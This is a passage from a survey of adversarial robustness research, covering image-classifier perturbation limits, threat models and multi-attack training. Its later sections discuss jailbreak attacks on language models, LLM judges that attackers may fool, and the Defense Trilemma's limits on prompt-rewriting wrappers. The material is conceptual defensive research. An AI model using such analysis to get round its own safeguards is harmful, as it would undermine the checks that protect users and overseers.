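They built a small problem to show how this could happen. The first feature is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the correct class. A second feature is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the class in the world at large, matching it perhaps 50.5% of the time. But whoever collected the dataset removed unusual cases, so there the second feature matches the class, say, 95.5% of the time. A classifier that uses only the second feature is then 95.5% accurate on the dataset, even if an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.99, because that isn't enough to reverse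 the second feature's sign. But the same attacker can move the first feature from 0.5 to −0.49, which changes the correct class but not the classifier's answer, so the classifier's robust accuracy measured against the true labels is zero.

Adversarial training favours the misleading feature here because it is hard to erase, whereas the faint features in Tsipras and colleagues' problem are informative but easy to erase. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels is a misleading feature of this kind in MNIST. It helps to identify an 8 in the dataset and withstands changes of 0.4, but bright pixels alone don't make a digit an 8.

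The same problem arises with larger images. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph, and random noise of the same Euclidean length was hardly visible. They also cite work by others in which changing pixel values by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale made a cat look like a shower curtain, and changes of 25 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. The usual limits are smaller, at 4 on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-10, so the MNIST results don't imply that current image classifiers are already as badly affected. These classifiers could become so if researchers pursue robustness to larger changes.

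### The conflict between sensitivity and invariance

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the correct labelling c if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Pixel distances on images are plainly not aligned. For an input x, let

$$\epsilon^{*}(x)=\min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : c(x+\Delta)\neq c(x)\}$$

be the size of the smallest change that puts x in another class. (The definition leaves out pictures that belong to no class at all.) If the distance is misaligned at x, there is an input x₂ of another class at distance ε*(x), and an input x₁ of the same class farther away. The theorem concerns a classifier that is right about x and gives a constant answer within ε of it:

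- If ε is below ε*(x), the classifier may still be wrong at x₁. It can be too sensitive.
- If ε is above ε*(x), the classifier must be wrong at x₂. It is too insensitive.

Suppose negative inputs lie between −1 and −0.1 on a number line and positive ones between 0.1 and 1, with the boundary at 0. At x = 0.1, a robustness test with ε = 0.3 requires the same answer everywhere from −0.2 to 0.4, so a classifier that is correct at x must also answer "positive" at −0.1, which is wrong. With ε = 0.05, the test covers only 0.05 to 0.15 and avoids this problem, but a classifier can pass it and still be wrong at 0.3.

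A classifier that passes the test at too large a radius must make an error, while passing at too small a radius does not rule errors out. Even the flawless classifier fails the test at ε = 0.3. The theorem rules out any single radius that guarantees correct answers everywhere.

Testing for only one kind of error can miss the other. Jacobsen and colleagues returned to the two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with a classifier that measures distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the coordinates. It is almost perfect on random test points, but an attacker can use the ignored coordinates to move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer. The standard attack, which keeps each point on the sphere where it starts, finds no errors on the inner sphere and would miss this failure.

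### Robustness that adapts to the local distance

In 2021, two pairs of researchers independently proposed the same fix, which lets the required region depend on how far away the other class is.

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, start from the most accurate possible classifier, extended to inputs that never occur by giving each the class of the nearest input that does. Around each x they draw the largest ball on which this ideal classifier is constant. A classifier h has an *adaptive robust error* at x if it is wrong there or if its answer varies inside that ball. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, use the same ideal classifier but a region that need not be a ball:

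$$V_x=\{x' : \text{dist}(x,x') < \text{dist}(x',\text{ the nearest input of another class})\}.$$

On the number line above, the three rules require a constant answer in different places:

| Input | Fixed radius of 0.3 | Chowdhury and Urner | Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.2 | everything above 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0 to 2 | everything above 0.45 |

The fixed radius is too large near the boundary and smaller than necessary far from it. If inputs are spread evenly over the two intervals, the flawless classifier has an original-label robust error of 22% with the fixed radius and 0% with either adaptive rule.

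The mismatch can be worse than this. Suppose that only −0.1 and 0.1 ever occur, equally often. The flawless classifier has a robust error of 1 at ε = 0.3, while a classifier that always answers "positive" has 1/2, the lowest possible. Chowdhury and Urner use a similar two-point problem to show that the most accurate and the most robust classifiers can disagree on half of all inputs. No amount of data lets a learner approach both the lowest ordinary error and the lowest robust error on such a problem. They also proved that the conflict is slight when few inputs lie within the chosen radius of the boundary. In the example above, any radius below 0.1 would avoid it.

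Adaptive regions remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy by construction. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that the ideal classifier is correct throughout V_x as often as the most accurate classifier is correct at x alone. No equally accurate classifier can have strictly larger regions everywhere, though one might have larger regions at some inputs. Chowdhury and Urner titled a later version of their paper *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022).

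Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri showed that the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which takes a majority vote among the k closest training examples, can meet this definition if each region is shrunk slightly. They keep only the points whose distance from x is less than κ times their distance from the other class, where κ can be any number below 1. As the number n of training examples grows, the rule's accuracy over the whole of these smaller regions approaches the best ordinary accuracy, provided that k grows faster than log n but more slowly than n. Ordinary accuracy approaches the same limit even if k grows arbitrarily slowly.

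The stronger condition is needed because the rule has to be right at every point of a region. Suppose k = 9 and a quarter of the nearby labels are wrong at random. About one in twenty groups of nine will have a wrong majority. This lowers ordinary accuracy slightly, but an attacker needs only one such group within reach. Larger groups make a wrong majority much rarer.

Some other methods also succeed, such as weighted votes in which distant examples lose influence quickly. Methods that divide the space into cells and take a vote in each can fail, because an attacker can reach some cells that never contain a training example.

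### When the defender does not know the boundary

The obvious objection is that the regions depend on the boundary between the classes, which the defender is trying to learn. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri concede that nobody can compute V_x in practice. They could measure it in their experiments only because they used synthetic data. Tramèr and colleagues proved that the difficulty is general. Finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the original problem, because under such a distance the nearest labelled example always has the right class, so one example per class would be enough to classify everything correctly.

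Chowdhury and Urner respond by using the training data to estimate the distance. Around each training example they draw a ball whose radius is half the distance to the nearest example with a different label, and they give every point in the ball that example's label. Balls with different labels can't overlap, so no point gets two labels. They proved that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on points from these balls still approaches perfect accuracy if every input has one correct class.

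This theorem is about accuracy on unaltered inputs and doesn't guarantee adaptive robustness. Its sample size is also not a practical guide, because it includes a factor of 3 for every dimension, and these factors multiply to about 10³⁷⁴ for an MNIST digit.

With few examples, the estimated radius may be too large. On the number line, if the closest negative example to 0.1 in the training set is −0.5, the radius is 0.3 and the ball again extends to −0.2. More data would fix this, since the radius falls towards 0.1 as examples near −0.1 are added.

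For images, more data may not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues found that the closest MNIST training digits of different classes differ by 0.737 in at least one pixel. If the radius were half the distance to the nearest image of another class, it would be at least 0.37 for every digit. Yet changes of 0.3 made by hand were enough to change the class of a quarter of digits, and changes of 0.4 were enough for most. On CIFAR-10, the radius would be at least 27 on the 0–255 scale, which is larger than the change of 25 that misled people. One could use a smaller fraction than half, but the dataset can't be used to determine how much smaller.

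The repair removes the conflict with accuracy on inputs that occur, but it labels all other inputs by their distance from those. This seems to be its most serious weakness, because if the altered digits never occur in the dataset, even the ideal classifier may label them differently than people would.

Knowing which changes preserve the correct answer can help. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that an attacker had first rotated and shifted, then altered pixel by pixel. People agree that the rotations and shifts don't change a digit's class. These networks agreed with people more often about digits that had changed class, but those trained for large changes still did worse than an ordinary network. In a constructed problem, the defender can know exactly which changes preserve the correct answer. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) studies a problem where the correct answer is a number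 that depends only on the input's position along one known direction. The attacker may move the input only at right angles to that direction, which leaves the correct answer the same, so any large change in the prediction is a failure of the predictor.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) also traces the trade-off to requiring the answer to stay constant. It instead proposes *local equivariance*, which means that the output should change in a way that corresponds to the change in the input.

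### Which impossibility theorems survive

A threat model that lets an attacker change the correct class is too lax to show that robustness is impossible. In the problem with only −0.1 and 0.1, every classifier has an original-label robust error of at least 1/2 at ε = 0.3, but this measure can count correct answers as errors. When an attacker moves 0.1 to −0.1, a perfect classifier outputs "negative", which is correct for the new input but differs from the original label. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues made an early objection of this kind in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018). They attributed the apparent conflict between accuracy and robustness to an inexact definition of an adversarial perturbation, and proved that classifiers with both properties exist under a corrected definition.

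True-label error keeps the attacker's powers but counts only wrong answers. If every input has one correct class, the flawless classifier then has no robust error at all, so no theorem that condemns every classifier can survive the switch. Limits on learners, or on classifiers that already make errors, may survive:

| Result | Does it survive the switch to true-label error? |
|---|---|
| Robust no-free-lunch theorem (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner) | Yes, if the correct class is constant on each perturbation set |
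| Need for more data in the Gaussian problem (Schmidt and colleagues) | Yes, almost unchanged |
| Two concentric spheres (Gilmer and colleagues) | Yes, since the attack stays on one sphere |
| Concentration theorem of 2018 (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | Yes, since it already counts true-label errors |
| Limit on imperfect classifiers (Dohmatob, 2019) | Yes, if every input has one correct class |
| Conflict between accuracy and robustness (Tsipras and colleagues) | Only if the attack leaves the correct class alone |
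| Bounds that include perfect classifiers (Fawzi, Shafahi and their colleagues; Dohmatob, 2020) | No, not for perfect classifiers |

Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner's theorem still holds when errors are counted against the true label of the changed input, because some classifier has no robust error on their problem. If that classifier's answers are the correct labelling, no permitted change to an input that occurs can alter its correct class, so both ways of counting errors give the same result. Wolpert's tie in the two-cluster example also held under true labels when the average covered all labellings.

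In the Gaussian example with 10,000 entries, the best classifier's evidence for the right class averages 10,000 and varies by about 500. The attacker can lower it by at most 2,500, so the correct class almost never changes. Nearly all the failures are therefore real errors by a learner with too little data.

The true-label impossibility result for learners needs no switch, though it depends on attacks that change the correct class.

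The conflict between accuracy and robustness in Tsipras and colleagues' problem is real if the attacker changes only the measurements and not the input's true class. But if the sign of the average of the faint features defines the class, a classifier that uses this average is never wrong, even under attack.

In the first of Liu's two general examples, a small perturbation exchanges the inputs of two classes, so accuracy measured against the original labels falls from A to 1 − A. Liu notes that these perturbations all change the correct class. Measured against the correct labels for the perturbed inputs, accuracy would still be A.

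The second example replaces each input with another of the same class in which a helpful feature has the opposite sign. Liu states that accuracy after the replacement is at most f/(1 − f) times the original error rate, where f is the share of inputs on which the feature matches the class. This bound can't hold for every classifier, because one that makes no errors would still classify every replacement correctly, even though the bound limits its accuracy to zero.

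## Attackers who are not limited to small changes

A fixed limit on the size of a change can include inputs of another class, and it can exclude changes that keep the class the same and still fool the classifier. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot gave an example of the second problem in 2018. A defender proves that a classifier has no adversarial examples in a max-norm ball of radius ε around x, so no change of at most ε per pixel alters its answer. An attacker then finds a new way to modify x that doesn't change its class but changes some pixels by far more than ε. The proof remains correct but doesn't cover this attack.

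*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that people hardly notice when a photograph is shifted by one pixel, but the change is large by any of the usual distance measures. Where a cat's white whisker crosses dark fur, a pixel might go from 200 to 30, while the proof covers changes of up to 2. The defender's hoped-for advantage therefore depends on attackers making only the changes the defender planned for.

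### What real attackers can submit

Gilmer and colleagues classified attackers by the inputs they can submit, and looked for a real security problem to match each kind.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | No convincing one found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
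| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Getting past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

More than fifty papers on defences had given the attacker a random input from the dataset and limited how much the attacker could change it. This setting is closest to the first row of the table, the only row without an example. Attackers often benefit from being hard to notice but rarely depend on it. People who watch a pirated boxing match will put up with cropping and odd borders. Spammers make their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Several papers had used the example of a stop sign with tiny alterations that mislead a self-driving car, but it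 is easier for someone who wants to cause a crash to knock the sign over.

The simplest attacker that Gilmer and colleagues consider submits unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Bunzel's most robust CIFAR-10 classifier misclassifies about 6.4% of unaltered photographs, so this attacker would need about 16 attempts on average. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, which makes this attack easier.

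Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this in a separate passage. He thought the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that designers should estimate how often attackers will be present. In one comparison in the paper, a robust network was a better choice than an ordinary one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested an MNIST classifier that nobody had broken with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They altered only the background, meaning pixels more than two steps away from any bright part of the digit. The digits remained easy to read, but the classifier's robust accuracy was 0%. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also fooled the classifier, after a median of six attempts.

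A larger ball would not solve this, because the background changes were so big that a ball containing them would also contain digits of other classes. Even the 0.3 ball, which is too small to contain the background changes, allows changes that alter the class of some digits.

### The case for small balls

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend the usual limits on perturbation size as a test. They agree that small balls don't match real threats well and that passing the test doesn't make a system safe. But they argue that a system that fails it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. The test is also precise, whereas a claim of robustness without stated limits on the attacker is either impossible to refute or trivially false. By this standard, an attack from outside the ball does not refute the defender's claim, though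 it may show that the defence has little practical use.

This seems right when the real attacker can make every change in the ball, as somebody who uploads image files can. It is less clear in other cases. A person with a few stickers can't control every pixel a car's camera records, and malware authors can't use a change that stops their program from working. A classifier that fails on small balls might still withstand these attackers.

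According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and others introduced attacks confined to a small ball around the input as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would carry over to other problems. The best solutions turned out to be networks trained directly against such attacks, and their robustness did not seem to carry over.

### Conflicts between kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that it can be impossible to train a classifier to resist even two kinds of change. They call two kinds of change *mutually exclusive* if every classifier's robust error, averaged over the two, is at least 1/K, where K is the number of classes. With two equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 1/2, which is the lowest possible for such a pair.

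Their example is Tsipras and colleagues' problem, with its one strong feature and many faint ones. A max-norm attacker may change every feature by up to 2η. An *l1 attacker* has a total budget of 2, which can go on one feature or be spread over many. With 1,000 faint features and a strong feature that is right 70% of the time, the robust accuracies are:

| Classifier | Max-norm attacker | l1 attacker | Average |
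|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the average of the faint features | 0.1% | 99.8% | 50% |
| Uses the strong feature | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| Always gives the same answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The l1 attacker can use its whole budget to turn the strong feature from +1 to −1. The same change of 2 would hardly affect the sum of the faint features, which is typically about 95.

No classifier can average above 50% robust accuracy across the two attacks. Suppose that, on every input, the max-norm attacker reverses the faint features and the l1 attacker reverses the strong feature. After the max-norm attack, an input of class +1 has faint features typical of class −1, and its strong feature is +1 70% of the time. An input of class −1 has the same distribution after the l1 attack, because its faint features are unchanged and its strong feature, which was −1 70% of the time, is now +1 70% of the time. Any answer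 that is right for one of these inputs is wrong for the other. The same is true with the classes exchanged, so the two robust errors add up to at least 1.

As with Tsipras and colleagues' own limit, more data can't help, and the conflict is real only if neither attack changes the correct class.

Tramèr and Boneh proved nearly the same result for max-norm changes combined with small rotations and shifts, in a version of the problem where the strong feature is also noisy. The features form a grid, and a rotation or shift can move the strong feature to any of N positions. The average robust error is at least 1/2 minus a term of order 1/√N. A classifier that ignores all N positions is unaffected by the movement, but it then relies on the faint features, which the max-norm attacker can reverse.

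The conflict was milder on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained some networks against a single kind of change each, and trained joint networks against whichever attack was strongest for each image. If there were no conflict, a joint network could do as well against both attacks as the weaker of the two single-attack networks does against its own.

| Images and attacks | Weaker specialist, own attack | Joint network, attacker picks either kind | Joint network, attacker mixes both kinds |
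|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, max-norm and rotation | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, max-norm and rotation | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, max-norm and l1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |

The joint networks lost 5 to 8 points. Some of this loss may come from overfitting rather than a true conflict, since the CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images. But training against a single kind of change was much worse. The CIFAR-10 network trained only against max-norm changes scored 71.0% against max-norm attacks, but 16.4% when the attacker could choose between max-norm and l1 changes.

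The last column of the table is for an attacker who combines, for example, half of the permitted rotation with half of the permitted pixel changes. An attacker gains nothing by mixing max-norm and l1 changes against a linear classifier, because the mixture's effect is a weighted average of the two separate effects and can't exceed the larger one. Rotations don't combine in this way, and mixing them with pixel changes was far more damaging.

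The worst result was on MNIST, where a network trained against max-norm, l1 and straight-line attacks together had a robust accuracy of only about 50%. It had learned to ignore pixels below a certain brightness, which stops max-norm attacks. This also made the standard attack programs fail, because they search for small changes that slightly raise the network's error, and small changes below the threshold have no effect. During training, the network therefore seemed to resist l1 and straight-line attacks as well, but attacks that search in other ways later broke it.

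### Training against many kinds of change

The problem persists in recent work. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) builds a network from several specialist parts, with a router that chooses among them for each image. Because an attacker might steer an image to the wrong specialist, the method excludes any specialist that is too weak against one of the three limits. It beat the best earlier method tested by a little over 2 points on each of two image collections. Even so, it classified only 18.2% of CIFAR-100 images correctly under all three attacks. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the figure was 39.7%, compared with 73.6% for unaltered images.

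Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, used 21 attacks, including simulated snow, fog, blur and image compression. They took a CIFAR-10 network already trained against max-norm changes and briefly trained it further on one attack at a time. Across all the attacks tested, the total loss in robust accuracy was larger than the total gain. Training on size-limited pixel changes improved robustness to most of the other attacks, but training on most of the others reduced robustness to size-limited pixel changes.

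Choosing a new attack at every step worked much better. The weighted average of robust accuracy rose from 33.5% to 51.8%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 82.9% to 85.3%. However, an attacker needs only one attack that works, and a network that is right 52% of the time against each of 21 attacks may withstand all of them on far fewer images.

These networks were also trained on the attacks later used to test them. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* notes that most defences are still designed for one threat chosen in advance and do much worse against attacks outside it. The 2026 sample bounds don't help with this, because they require the learner to know the perturbation set.

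### Language models

Researchers have not agreed on a distance or a perturbation set for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) that this makes robustness harder to define, achieve and measure.

Replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog changes the correct answer, so it is not an interesting attack on an image classifier. Researchers therefore required the altered picture to stay close to the original. But if a language model should never give instructions for building a bomb, that rule applies to every prompt. There is no original to stay close to, so researchers usually let the attacker submit any text. This is the unconstrained attacker in the last row of Gilmer and colleagues' table.

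A language model that refuses every request is safe against this attacker but useless, so a test of a defence must also measure usefulness. No single test set can cover everything people use these models for.

It is also hard to tell when an attack has succeeded. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues warn that such judges are less reliable than people, that attackers may be able to fool them, and that a defence built like the judge can score well without being effective. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers can't always repeat a result. In 2025 people still found stronger attacks than automatic searches did, so a defence that survived the searches could still be weak.

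Rando and colleagues discuss several objections, including that the field has moved on from toy problems to real ones, largely as Gilmer and colleagues had asked. Another is that it may be easier to prevent one kind of output everywhere than to classify every input correctly. They reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard to define what counts as revealing it or to check that a model never will. They want researchers to keep demonstrating real weaknesses, even where "harm" has no exact definition, and to keep studying narrow problems that allow exact measurement. They see little hope of solving the broad problems if researchers can't solve the narrow ones.

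### The Defense Trilemma

One way to protect a language model is a *wrapper*, a program that rewrites prompts before the model receives them. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved a limit on what wrappers can do, and a computer has checked the proof. Let f(x) be a score for how unsafe the model's response to prompt x is, where a response is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. Three properties seem desirable in a wrapper D:

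- continuity: similar prompts get similar rewrites;
- preserved usefulness: D(x) = x for every safe prompt;
- completeness: f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt.

The theorem assumes that f is continuous, that some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece. Under these conditions, no wrapper has all three properties.

To see why, let the prompts be the points on a line from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The wrapper must leave every prompt below 0.5 unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. The score there is 0.5, which is not below τ.

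This failure can be very small. A wrapper that sends every x above 0.5 to 1 − x is continuous and makes all of those prompts safe, so it fails only at 0.5. If a response with a score of 0.5 is harmless in practice, this failure doesn't matter, and Bhatt and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with this in mind. Under a further assumption about f and D, they also prove that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe if the score rises too steeply near the boundary for the wrapper to compensate.

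The main theorem does not apply directly to text because prompts are discrete strings, which do not form a connected space. Every wrapper on a discrete space is continuous, so requiring continuity rules none out. A wrapper for text could in principle leave every safe prompt unchanged and replace every unsafe one with the same harmless sentence.

Bhatt and colleagues answer this in two ways. First, they show that scores for any finite set of prompts can be extended to a continuous function on a connected space, where the theorem applies. But the point at which the wrapper fails may then lie between real prompts, where no user can reach it. Second, they prove a version for finite sets, in which a complete wrapper that preserves usefulness must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. The harmless sentence does this, and they agree that this is how such a defence works, not a failure.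 Anyone who wants to detect attacks must therefore look at the prompts before the wrapper changes them.

Their own experiment suggests that giving up continuity may do little harm. They scored prompts for an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and arranged them on a grid by two features of the wording. Of the 82 occupied cells, 66 were above the threshold. They simulated discontinuous wrappers that could move a prompt a limited number of steps across the grid. With one step, 55 cells were still above the threshold, and with eight steps none were. However, moving points on a grid is much easier than recognising and rewriting real prompts, and the theorem doesn't address how a wrapper would identify unsafe prompts.

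The theorem also does not cover safety training, filters on the model's output, programs that reject prompts outright or human review. It concerns wrappers for one model with one score. Bhatt and colleagues compare it to the no-free-lunch theorems, although it does not average over problems.

### What one guarantee implies about another

A guarantee against one perturbation set extends to another set only if the first contains the second. Suppose a defender proves that a CIFAR-10 classifier withstands every change of up to 8 out of 255 per colour value, or 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof therefore covers any change whose straight-line (l2) length or l1 total is at most 0.031. But Wang and colleagues test against an l2 length of 0.5 and an l1 total of 12, which are about 16 and 380 times as large. The classifier may withstand these larger changes, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

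If a defender measures robustness to two sets of changes separately, the results bound how often an attacker who can choose between the sets will succeed. A classifier that fails on 30% of inputs under one attack and 35% under another fails on between 35% and 65% when the attacker can choose. *S2O* (2026), which also trains networks against several limits, states the lower bound as the rule that accuracy against a union of attacks can't exceed the lowest accuracy against any one of them. The two measurements don't limit an attacker who combines both kinds of change in one input, because the combined change may belong to neither set.

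Robustness to one set of perturbations can imply weakness against another. In Tramèr and Boneh's example, the robust accuracies against the max-norm and l1 attackers add up to at most 100%, so a classifier with 70% against the max-norm attacker can have no more than 30% against the l1 attacker.
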